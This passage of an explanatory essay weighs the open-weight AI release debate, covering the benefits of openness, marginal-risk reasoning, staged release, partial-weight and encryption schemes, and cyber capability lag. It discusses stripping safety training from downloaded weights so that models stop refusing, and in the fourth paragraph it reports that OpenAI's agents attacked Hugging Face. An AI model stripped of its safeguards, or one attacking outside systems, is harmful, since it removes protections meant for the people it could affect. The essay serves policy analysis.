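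The argument for openness starts with the benefits that restriction would remove, which Toh and Jain themselves list: people can run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, reproduce research, audit models independently and avoid depending on a few large companies. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Much of the evidence about stripping safety training exists only because researchers could download the weights.

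Defenders of open release also ask for evidence of added risk. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to Toh and Jain. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if capabilities grew. On this view, a new release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other sources.

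Judging a release by the risk it adds is reasonable, but it depends on a fair comparison. Comparing a new stripped model with an older one that still refuses exaggerates the added risk, because attackers can strip the older model too. The standard can also permit a large total increase in risk over a series of releases that each add only a little. And because nobody can recall published weights, evidence that arrives after a release can only inform decisions about later ones.

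Both sides also disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, saying that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware group, which can change its tactics in a week. The capability lost by fine-tuning away safety training hardly affects this argument, since defenders can use the model as released and attackers can accept a small loss.

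A staged release is a possible compromise, in which the developer first offers the model through its own service, watches how people use it, tests stripped versions internally, and then publishes the weights if the results are acceptable. Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to give users part of a model, such as keeping some layers on the developer's server, but these are slow and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer can also encrypt the whole model so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it, but this currently works only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters.

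Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, so holding one back for three months could lengthen that lag by almost half or more. The delay would give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities that closed models have already found, but it would also keep researchers and smaller companies waiting, and a rival could publish a similar model in the meantime. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models, and The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet apply to open ones.
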